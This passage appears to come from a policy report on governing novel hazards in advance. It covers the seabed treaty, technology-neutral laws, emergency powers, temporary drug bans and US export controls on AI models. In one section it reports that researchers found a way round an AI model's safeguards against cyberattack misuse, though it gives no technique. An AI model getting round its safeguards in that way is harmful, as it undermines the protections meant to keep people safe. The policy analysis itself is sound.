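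The rule did make the Council work faster, but its members still had to agree, and the voting rules made that harder. The Council needs consensus to adopt mining regulations, so any one member can hold them up. Approving a particular mining plan is easier. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that also includes a majority in each of four groups of states. Three of these groups have four members each, so two states voting together in any one of them could save the plan. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally goes through after 60 days.

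That default, which lets an activity go ahead if negotiators miss the deadline for its rules, made sense to governments that feared obstruction of a useful industry. A dangerous technology needs the opposite default, so a treaty on pathogens should keep the activity forbidden if the rules are unfinished at the deadline.

### The session of July 2026

Five years after Nauru's request, the Authority met again in Jamaica. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records progress on test mining and on who really controls a contractor, but no mining code. Delegates still disagreed about how to price environmental damage, share revenue and compensate countries with mines on land. Some had begun to wonder whether there would be much revenue. By the end of the session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Negotiations will continue into 2027,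 according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

The Authority was also having difficulty with enforcement. In January it had asked its 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. All replied that they had nothing to report, and two called the request unlawful. In May, two subsidiaries of The Metals Company took the Authority to court. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the tribunal's seabed chamber. The judges ordered the Authority to explain the procedure behind its inquiry. Two days later the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract, and many members stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry.

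### American licences

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it or joined the convention. Its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, passed in 1980, was little used for decades. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permits under that law, and a month later President Trump ordered officials to speed up the permitting process.

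By September 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, had certified the company's application to explore. Conservation groups sued, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) accuses the agency of withholding documents from the public. The company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The exploration leases that Washington awarded in November are separate, because they cover American federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

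The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* makes the legal case for going outside the Authority, arguing that a group of states cannot use a treaty to abolish the rights of a state that chose not to join it. The Authority's members reply that it alone may license mining in the Area and that unilateral mining would violate international law. In July they still could not agree to ask the court for an advisory opinion on the question. Meanwhile, applications outside the Authority already overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise.

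### What the seabed rules achieved

The Authority has more than 170 members and has regulated exploration since 2000. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Contractors must study the environment and report their findings, so governments know more about the deep sea than they would have otherwise. The principle of common heritage has also lasted four decades, and because of it even governments that want mining have to argue about sharing the proceeds.

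Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially, but the treaty is only part of the reason, because mining was unprofitable for most of the period. The lack of a mining code seems to have had some effect recently, since many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned and blame the missing rules.

The advance regime failed to produce operating rules, a formula for sharing revenue or a way to bind the country most likely to go ahead alone. Governments had more than 40 years, so lack of time can't be the main explanation. They settled the principles and institutions early, but left the questions about money and acceptable damage until companies were ready to mine. By then each government could see much more clearly what it stood to lose from each answer.

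This is discouraging for treaties on fast-moving hazards, but a mining code is harder to negotiate in one respect, because it has to divide profits. States should find it easier to agree to prevent an outcome that would hurt all of them, such as the release of a contagious pathogen.

### MacAskill's convention

William MacAskill, co-author of the century-in-a-decade estimate, has proposed that states agree in advance to negotiate, rather than agree on the results. His proposal is for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, which here means a period in which AI makes technology advance many times faster than before. It appears in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* under January 2026.

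Under a plan MacAskill describes, the United States would commit now to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI-accelerated science passed a threshold marking its start. A panel of experts would decide when the threshold had been reached, using AI tests and data on investment and the economy. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on problems with little or no regulation, including new weapons of mass destruction and technologies nobody had yet thought of. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still have the final say, since it might not accept the plan otherwise.

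The plan doesn't require guessing which hazard will come first. Delegates would know more than negotiators do today and would have better AI to help them. A known date or trigger would also give researchers a reason to prepare drafts. MacAskill presents the plan as a rough sketch and acknowledges that it would help little if AI progress took off within days.

One month is very short compared with the seabed talks, which took four years to revise a treaty that was already written. The resulting 1994 agreement then took two more years to enter into force. AI could speed up the drafting, but governments would still have to decide what they were willing to give up. The convention would have a better chance if delegates arrived with finished drafts and agreed only to a temporary ban on the most dangerous work. They could apply the ban provisionally from the first day and include an adjustment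 procedure for tightening it later.

Verification would have to start before the threshold, because inspectors could not set up a system for monitoring large computing centres in a month. The Authority's letter to its contractors shows how little a regulator learns by asking companies to report themselves. Because the pause is short, a country that cheated would gain about a month at most. The treaties that came out of the convention would not have this protection, since a ban on a new biological weapon, for example, would have to cover many small laboratories for decades.

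Defection is a greater danger after the convention than during it. If the United States were clearly ahead in AI by then, it would gain by leaving. MacAskill replies that it might keep its promises anyway, and that the treaties could include guarantees, such as requiring further AI development to go through an international project. The American record is not reassuring, since the United States stayed out of the seabed convention even after the revision met many of its objections, left the Iran deal, and rejected the new health regulations. The pause would be harder to abandon if it rested on an act of Congress rather than a president's promise, though a later Congress could repeal the act. The threshold would also have to come early enough that other countries could still seriously penalize a state that left.

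The remaining difficulty is getting countries outside the convention to join. MacAskill offers them a seat in return for pausing, but a seat is worth less if the host makes the decisions. States without advanced AI would give up almost nothing to qualify, while China, whose participation matters most, would give up a month of work for limited influence. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave outsiders a stronger reason to join, and the convention could adopt similar restrictions on advanced chips or laboratory equipment. Without such pressure, a state that stayed away could respond to any resulting treaty with the same argument that American supporters of seabed mining use now.

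## Laws written around effects instead of named technologies

Legislators and treaty negotiators who write rules in advance have to decide what to cover without knowing what scientists will invent. Congress's 1992 law on home taping described one kind of device, but consumers bought another. A *technology-neutral law* names no particular technology, in the hope of covering later ones too. Several governments have passed such laws, and some are now old enough to judge.

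### Three ways to draft

Drafters can describe a thing by its function or by why someone has it. They can also write an *outcome-based rule*, which states a result to achieve or avoid and leaves the method open, or impose a general duty of care and let a court decide afterwards whether someone has met it. The table gives an invented clause for each approach.

| Method | Sample clause | What has to be proved |
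|---|---|---|
| Function or purpose | Nobody may keep a material that can copy itself, except in types and quantities that peaceful work requires. | What the material can do and why its owner has it |
| Outcome | A laboratory must keep the yearly chance of an escape below 1 in 1,000, by any method it chooses. | How likely an escape is |
| Duty of care | Anyone who works with a self-replicating material must take reasonable care not to harm others. | What a careful person would have done |

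All these clauses would cover a material nobody has designed yet, but they leave difficult questions for later. The escape clause looks exact but is very hard to check. Inspectors relying on accident records alone would need about 3,000 laboratory-years without an escape, such as 100 similar laboratories over 30 years, to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one was below the limit. In practice they would have to inspect filters and procedures, which brings back much of the detail the drafters left out.

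### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit of 75 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance when they write a rule. With a standard, a court or agency does it after people have acted, and until then people have to guess or pay for advice. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply than standards. A standard is usually cheaper for conduct that is rare, or so varied that each case would need its own rule.

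Suppose a precise rule costs 500 units to write and 2 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 50 to write and 20 to apply. The rule costs 450 more at the start and saves 18 per use, so it becomes cheaper after 25 uses. If the hazard could take five forms and each needed its own rule, writing them would cost 2,500, and they would become cheaper than the standard only after about 136 uses.

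Even if accidents are rare, this argument doesn't necessarily apply to catastrophes, because every laboratory has to work out what "reasonable care" means before it starts work. If 1,000 laboratories each do so once, the standard costs 20,050 units and the five precise rules cost 4,500.

Mistakes can matter more than either cost. With only ten uses, the standard costs 250 and a single rule costs 520. But if one misreading causes 10,000 units of harm, the standard loses this advantage once it raises the chance of a misreading by 0.27 percentage points per use. A precise rule can also cause harm if it omits a danger its drafters did not foresee. Standards therefore seem best for hazards that nobody can yet describe and few people handle, while precise rules suit a known pathogen handled in hundreds of laboratories.

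### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This test, called the *general purpose criterion*, applies regardless of the agent's origin or method of production. Its wording therefore already covered genetically engineered bacteria when scientists first made them in 1973. It also covers viruses that laboratories build from published genetic sequences. The convention's members have repeatedly confirmed this broad reading.

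The criterion also permits medical uses. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax, but a government would have no peaceful explanation for holding tonnes of it. A simple list of forbidden organisms would not distinguish between these cases.

The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992.

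The programme plainly broke the treaty, so better wording would not have stopped it. The convention provided no inspectors, and a government that suspected a violation could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Still, a ban that depends on purpose makes cheating easier to hide. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, so an inspector needs evidence of intent. Quantity is a useful clue to intent with anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person, but a poor one with a contagious virus, because a single vial could start an epidemic.

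### The Psychoactive Substances Act

Britain used to ban recreational drugs mainly by listing chemicals or chemical families. Manufacturers responded by altering a molecule slightly and selling the result legally until ministers listed that too. Britain could impose temporary bans, but officials still had to identify each drug first. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead bans producing or supplying, for human consumption, any substance that stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and thereby affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state. Parliament exempted medicines, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and food, as well as activities such as health care and research.

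The definition has held up well in court. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), courts rejected defendants' arguments that nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine, that it was not psychoactive, and that the tests on synthetic cannabinoids were insufficient proof. The Home Office also found no evidence that the ban had harmed any exempt trade or activity, and Parliament had not needed to change the list of exemptions.

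The effects on the drug market were more mixed. Within six months, police had identified 332 shops that no longer sold the substances and another 31 that had closed. Street dealers took over much of the trade. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24, but not significantly among children, and it stayed high or rose in prisons. Deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

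New substances also kept appearing, although the evidence comes from a small number of samples. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had a reason to invent them, because the older drug law carries heavier penalties and other countries still ban drugs by name. In its review, the Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the drug-reform group Transform described the review as an admission of extensive failure. The ban covered the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Ministers also moved some of the most common substances into the older law within months. The review is therefore much better evidence that the definition works in court than that it changed how many people were harmed.

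Because the ban is defined by effects, it covers a new drug on the day somebody invents it, but enforcement still takes time. To prosecute, the police need a laboratory to match the seized substance to a reference sample. If nobody has tested that chemical before, they must decide whether to commission tests and wait for the results. A law against viruses "capable of spreading easily between people" would have a worse version of this problem, because the most direct proof would be an experiment that nobody should perform.

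### New Zealand's leaky homes

Until the early 1990s, New Zealand's building regulations prescribed particular materials and methods. A new code, in force from January 1993, instead specified how a building had to perform. Builders could follow approved documents or propose an "alternative solution" supported by tests, expert advice or comparison with those documents. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency, and that officials had prepared the change for about a decade.

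From the mid-1990s, builders in New Zealand put up many Mediterranean-style houses, with no eaves and a continuous layer of cladding over a timber frame. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain through cracks in the cladding. Many houses had no cavity to let the water drain, and from 1995 the timber was often untreated, so it rotted.

The failure came from a combination of decisions. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) points out that the industry adopted the house style and the untreated timber separately, for different reasons. Together these changes removed the defences that had kept older houses sound. Even people who had warned about individual changes did not foresee their full combined effect.

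Supervision was also poor. The government had ended its apprenticeship scheme for builders, and some inspectors approved houses without completing their checks, according to Mosley's *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (2025). An official inquiry found that often nobody took overall responsibility for a building. Local authorities ran much of the system, and according to *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, the code was not corrected as problems appeared because these authorities gave weak feedback.

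These weaknesses also appear outside housing. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) found gaps in accountability where regulators of food, fire and nuclear safety had moved from prescribing actions to overseeing systems or results. In an earlier article that Layton cites, May judged that the housing leaks would probably have occurred under the old building regulations too, but that officials would very likely have noticed and dealt with them before they became a crisis.

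The consultancy PwC estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes had failed and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Mosley reports an estimate of NZ$23 billion for 89,000 buildings. *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem*, from the Auckland University of Technology, puts the crisis at NZ$47 billion.

These totals do not answer whether the new code was a mistake, because it may also have made building cheaper. Layton adjusted PwC's figure to estimate the extra cost of the reform as of 1991:

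| Adjustment | Result, NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices | 5.6 |
| Spread over 1993–2020 and discount at 8 percent a year | 1.9 |
| Remove failures likely under the old regulations | 1.46 |
| Remove tax | 1.30 |
| Add buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

New Zealand built NZ$77.44 billion worth of buildings between 1993 and 2005, in 1991 prices. Layton concludes that an average productivity gain of about 1.8 percent would have covered the loss. But this calculation discounts the cost of the repairs and not the value of the buildings. If construction was spread evenly over the period, discounting both in the same way raises the necessary gain to about 3.5 percent. Layton also leaves out the damage to residents' health, which is hard to price. Both problems make it less likely that the reform was worthwhile, though it could still have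 been.

The leaky homes also tested the general duty of care. Owners could sue for negligence even though nobody had written that law with the new cladding in mind, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal held that councils owed them a duty. By then many builders had gone out of business. Each party at fault could be liable for the whole loss, so councils often paid the builders' share. Even so, the NZ Herald reports an estimate that homeowners were left about NZ$458 million out of pocket in disputes between 2008 and 2018. A ten-year limit on claims prevented other owners from suing. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses, built around 2000, whose serious defects came to light in 2024. The price of a unit fell from NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000.

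In 2004 New Zealand moved back towards prescriptive building rules. An outcome-based rule can work if somebody checks the outcome early and has the power to intervene. Because a government cannot recall a contagious organism the way it can repair a house that has leaked for years, it would have to test new containment methods before laboratories relied on them.

### The redesign of the EU AI Act

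Drafters can avoid naming a technology and still depend on an assumption about it. The European Union's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It placed strict duties on systems intended for sensitive uses in fields such as education or law enforcement, and few on those meant for harmless uses. The drafters avoided narrow technical terms so that the categories would last.

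In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot whose underlying model could discuss a diagnosis, write a story or produce software. Such a model cannot be classified by a single purpose. EU lawmakers had not yet adopted the AI Act, which became law in 2024, so they were able to add a chapter on general-purpose models, with further duties for the most capable.

The lawyer Thibault Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, cites the episode as proof that lawmakers cannot predict what AI will be able to do. He concludes that broad wording can cover new variants of something the drafters had in mind, but cannot fix a law whose organising idea has failed. For example, a court can decide that a new kind of exam-marking software belongs in the education category, but it cannot use a list of purposes to classify a model that serves nearly all of them.

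This argument is persuasive, but the failure was partial. The final Act still regulates many systems by use, alongside the new chapter. An AI system that marks exams raises much the same concerns whichever model runs it. The new chapter also rests on an assumption, because it regulates models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

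Laws on physical hazards could fail in the same way. Suppose a country has one law for living organisms and another for poisonous chemicals. A synthetic material that copied itself without being alive might fall outside both, however broadly they defined "organism" and "poison". A law based on what a hazard does would be safer, because it could make self-replication its own category.

### California's cost threshold

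SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a training cost of $100 million to identify dangerous models, rather than their purpose. DeepSeek's cheaper model soon made that threshold look outdated, although the comparison exaggerates how far total costs had fallen because DeepSeek's figure covered only one training run. The threshold is still a problem because the cost of a given ability falls over time.

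Winter and Bullock explain that earlier versions of the bill left more of the definition to a regulator, who could have updated it. Legislators seem to have added the fixed sum as a threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large companies. If the bill had become law, changing that sum would have required new legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

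A biosafety law that applied only to laboratories with equipment above a certain value would cover less of the dangerous work as equipment became cheaper. Lawmakers would do better to define the regulated work by what it can produce, and use equipment cost only to decide which laboratories to inspect first.

### Vagueness, selective enforcement and hidden assumptions

People need to know what a law forbids before they act. From 1995 to 1998, Montana required daytime drivers to keep to a reasonable speed but set no numerical limit, until the state's supreme court struck the standard down as too vague. Vague laws can harm science even if nobody is prosecuted, because a cautious university may abandon useful research and a reckless laboratory may decide that the law permits its work.

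Broad wording also gives officials more choice about whom to pursue. Dickinson argues that agencies never have the resources to pursue every violation, so political pressure, careers and publicity can influence which cases they bring. His extended example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986, when few people used computers, to stop hackers. The Act made it an offence to "exceed authorized access". It at first protected mainly government systems, but a 1996 amendment extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet.

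Once employers began setting rules for office computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court rejected this reading of the law six to three in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. By then, officials and companies had been able to exploit the uncertainty for decades.

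Dickinson treats this as a warning against laws written for a particular technology. It is equally a warning about general wording, since the trouble came from a broad phrase whose meaning changed as computers spread. The drafters had assumed that access to a computer was unusual and that exceeding that access was serious. Dickinson also cites the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress tried to make technology-neutral but which still led to unforeseen disputes over home video recorders and later streaming.

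The legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Lyria Bennett Moses have both criticized technology neutrality. Koops stresses that wording abstract enough to last can be too unclear to follow. Bennett Moses doubts that neutral drafting can save legislators from having to revise laws, because they cannot plan for changes they have not imagined. These are strong objections to relying on wording alone, but a law that names one device rests on the same hidden assumptions and is less adaptable.

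### Guidance, safe harbours and updated definitions

Regulators can reduce vagueness by publishing guidance with worked examples. A laboratory under a duty of reasonable care could then see how the regulator would judge a particular filter or experiment. Regulators can also revise guidance quickly, which helps when research is moving fast. But guidance usually does not bind a court, and Dickinson warns that agencies may use it to avoid the public scrutiny that comes with formal rulemaking.

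A *safe harbour* offers more certainty because anyone who follows a specified method counts as having complied. It lets lawmakers combine a broad duty with precise instructions for common cases. An ordinary laboratory could follow the approved method, while one doing unusual work would have to justify its own. But regulators must be able to withdraw an approved method quickly. New Zealand's timber treatment standard allowed untreated pine from 1995, so builders could follow official advice and still contribute to the damage.

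Regulators can also update definitions without a new statute. Schrepel recommends keeping fundamental principles in the main law and putting technical thresholds in secondary rules that officials can change more easily. He criticises the AI Act because the European Commission can amend its annexes but not its core definition of an AI system. His approach would also suit a biosafety law. The legislature would define the hazard class, and an agency would maintain the list of organisms and experiments it covers.

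Deciding how far that power should extend is harder. An agency that could change only the list could not respond to a new hazard outside the class, but letting it redefine the class could bring whole fields of research under its control. Winter and Bullock accept that such powers can raise constitutional problems and that agencies answer less directly to voters. They suggest political supervision and limits on what the legislature delegates. For dangerous biology, one reasonable compromise would be to let the agency add an organism immediately if it fits the statutory class, but require a vote before the agency extends the class.

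## Broad emergency powers compared with detailed advance rules

A legislature that cannot describe a hazard well enough to define a class for it can still give ministers or officials a general *emergency power*, which lets them make binding orders for a limited time once they find that an emergency exists. Such a law sets the procedure without specifying the hazard: who can declare an emergency, what they must find first, what they may then do, how long the emergency lasts and who can end it.

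### British and American law, clause by clause

Part 2 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is about as broad as emergency powers get. It lets ministers do by regulation almost anything Parliament could do by statute, including confiscating property, banning travel and changing other Acts. The main American power for health emergencies is section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. The right-hand column is based on the section's text on GovInfo, Counsel Stack's *Public health emergencies* and OpenJurist's *42 USC 247d*.

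| Question | UK, Civil Contingencies Act | US, section 319 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The monarch in council, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, after consulting health officials |
| On what finding? | An emergency has occurred or is about to, and new provision is necessary and urgent | A disease presents a public health emergency, or one "otherwise exists" |
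| What does it unlock? | Any provision an Act of Parliament could make | Grants, contracts and investigations, and waivers under other laws |
| What is off limits? | Conscription, strike bans, prison terms over three months, changes to the Human Rights Act | Anything that other law does not already allow |
| How long does it last? | 30 days, after which ministers can make new regulations | 90 days, renewable on the same facts |
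| What does the legislature do? | Both Houses must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations | Congress receives written notice within 48 hours |
| Who can end it early? | Both Houses, by resolution | The Secretary, or Congress by passing a law |

The British finding is much harder to make than the American one. Ministers must be satisfied that relying on existing law would risk serious delay, and must declare in writing that the measures are proportionate and respect human rights. The American test is close to circular, since an emergency exists when the Secretary determines that one does.

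The American declaration also does much less, mostly releasing money and relaxing rules. A separate law lets the Secretary limit legal liability for vaccines and treatments, as the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025) explains. ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary* lists another power, which lets the health department exempt people from the controls on dangerous pathogens for 30 days so that they can help in a response. None of these powers would close a laboratory, so a government that feared a new organism would need another statute to stop the work.

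Easy renewal has let American emergency declarations last for years. The Secretary declared a COVID-19 emergency in January 2020. After about a dozen renewals, it ended on 11 May 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The health department declared an opioid emergency in October 2017 and was still renewing it in 2025.

### The power Britain did not use

When COVID-19 arrived, British ministers imposed lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and put a separate Coronavirus Act through Parliament in seven days, rather than using the emergency powers in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirms that no government has ever used the Part 2 powers.

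Ministers could act quickly under the older law. On 23 March 2020, the prime minister told people to stay at home, and the regulations that made this enforceable took effect three days later. But this speed limited Parliament's oversight. By the end of the 2019–21 session, ministers had made 425 sets of COVID-19 regulations, 398 of them through procedures that let ministers make the law before Parliament considered it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers* (2022).

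The strictness of the 2004 Act helps explain why ministers avoided it. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* describes the Act as a last resort for when Parliament cannot pass a statute. Regulations made under it lapse after 30 days, whereas the Coronavirus Act required only a report every two months and a Commons debate every six months, as the Bennett School (2020) points out. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021), in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, argue that the government chose badly because it made the least use of the law best designed for the purpose. They also note that the Coronavirus Act gave the House of Lords no part in the six-monthly votes.

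An independent commission hosted by the Bingham Centre wanted framework laws designed in advance for health emergencies, and rejected the idea that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would generally be suitable. According to UK Parliament's summary, a Commons committee took a middle position, that the Act could have served as a stop-gap while MPs examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. The official COVID-19 inquiry has since asked the government to consider a similar interim role for the Act, and the Cabinet Office took evidence on this until October 2026.

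The stop-gap idea seems the best of these, because 30 days is long enough for Parliament to debate a bill but too short for ministers to manage a whole pandemic without one. Parliament would also have to tighten any looser laws that ministers could use to reach the same result without the safeguards.

### Temporary bans on new drugs

Drug law is the closest model for novel hazards, because governments have used fast powers against new substances for four decades. In the early 1980s, American chemists were selling altered versions of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, that were legal because they were not listed as controlled substances. The ordinary procedure for listing a drug requires a scientific and medical evaluation and a review of eight factors, which can take years, so Congress added a faster procedure in 1984.

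The Attorney General has delegated to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) the power to temporarily place a substance in Schedule I, the most restrictive category. The DEA must find this necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health. It then publishes a notice, informs the health department and waits at least 30 days before issuing the order.

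An order originally lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension. In 2012, Congress lengthened this to two years, with a possible one-year extension. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court, although a defendant can contest it at trial. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Touby v. United States* in 1991, reasoning that Congress had given the Attorney General enough guidance.

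Each order named particular chemicals, so manufacturers could evade it by altering the molecule, as they did in Britain. On 6 February 2018, 39 days after giving notice, the DEA banned all *fentanyl-related substances* at once. This order defined them as molecules whose structure differs from fentanyl's in one or more of five specified ways, so it covered thousands of possible compounds, most of which nobody had ever made.

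The agency had used the power more broadly than Congress had planned for. To make a temporary ban permanent, the government would normally evaluate each substance, which was unworkable for a class this size. Congress extended the order on the day it was due to expire in February 2020, and then extended it repeatedly, once for only three weeks. The HALT Fentanyl Act made the ban permanent on 16 July 2025, almost seven and a half years after the order. The Senate passed the act by 84 votes to 16, so the delay came more from disputes over the ban's terms, especially prison sentences and research, than from opposition to a ban.

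### What speed gained and what research lost

The Government Accountability Office's 2021 review of the class-wide ban found that law enforcement reports of fentanyl-related substances had fallen by almost 90 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the following two years. This is the best evidence that the ban worked. However, China, a major source, imposed a similar ban in May 2019, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two bans.

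The ban did not reduce deaths overall. Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Most of these came from ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell on the street. Opioids outside the banned class, such as nitazenes, also spread. A class-wide ban can block one family of substitutes without reducing the harm from the original drug.

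The quick ban made it harder for scientists to find out which of the banned substances were harmless or even useful. Anyone who studies a Schedule I drug needs a special registration, an approved protocol and secure storage, and many laboratories would rather study something else. When government scientists tested a small number of the banned compounds, some had little or no opioid effect, and at least one appeared to block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does.

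The 2025 law shortened the registration process for some research, including federally funded projects. It did not adopt a 2021 Biden administration proposal to quickly lift controls on compounds that turned out not to be dangerous. A similar ban on a family of viruses would need both provisions from the first day, because vaccine makers work with close relatives of disease-causing viruses.

Britain's equivalent is milder. Since 2011 the Home Secretary has been able to make a *temporary class drug order* for a substance that people are misusing, or are likely to misuse, with possible harmful effects. The Home Secretary must normally first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body, with a shorter procedure for urgent cases. The order takes effect at once, but lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days, not counting long recesses. It lasts at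 most a year.

Suppliers of a drug under a temporary order face up to 14 years in prison, but possessing it for personal use is not an offence. The first order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine. Parliament moved the drug into the permanent law the following February, which is how a temporary power ought to work. This case was easier than the American one because officials had a single chemical to evaluate.

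### Export controls on two AI models

In June 2026 the US government applied an old general power to something its drafters did not have in mind. Export law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect immediately and skips the usual public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

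On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The ban applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

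David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities that weaker public models could also find. No independent body had examined the evidence before the government acted.

Export law fit the controls poorly. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Export law also covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into a model doesn't receive the model itself. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible,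 because the definition of technology includes information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. A customer sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models. But the power could only switch access off or on, and it unintentionally affected Americans. A biology laboratory that received such an order would know which of its staff were foreign, so it could send them home and continue the dangerous work.

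Two months earlier, Winter and Bullock had warned that a government without enough regulatory capacity might act clumsily and too harshly once alarmed. The episode fits that warning fairly well. The arrangement that followed has been no clearer. Conner (2026) observes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that framework voluntary in name only.

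### Evidence on abuse and effectiveness

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions by how easily they let a government declare an emergency and how much additional power it then gains. In one study they compared these scores with deaths in natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity. If emergency powers helped governments save lives, countries with stronger powers should have had fewer deaths.

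Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that some governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more afterwards where governments could declare emergencies more easily.

This is a serious warning, but it does not show that emergency powers cause deaths. Countries that write strong powers into their constitutions may also have weaker administrations or harsher politics, and statistical adjustment cannot fully remove these differences. Earthquakes and floods also differ from a dangerous discovery, because rescue after a flood depends more on supplies and local organisation than on legal authority, while a government needs legal authority above all to stop an experiment. The finding about rights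 probably applies better to dangerous discoveries, because it concerns how officials behave once they have the power.

The American record supports the worry about powers that never end. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to restrain presidents, but a president can renew an emergency every year by giving notice. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has lasted more than four decades. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 it voted twice to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions.

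### Limits set by American courts

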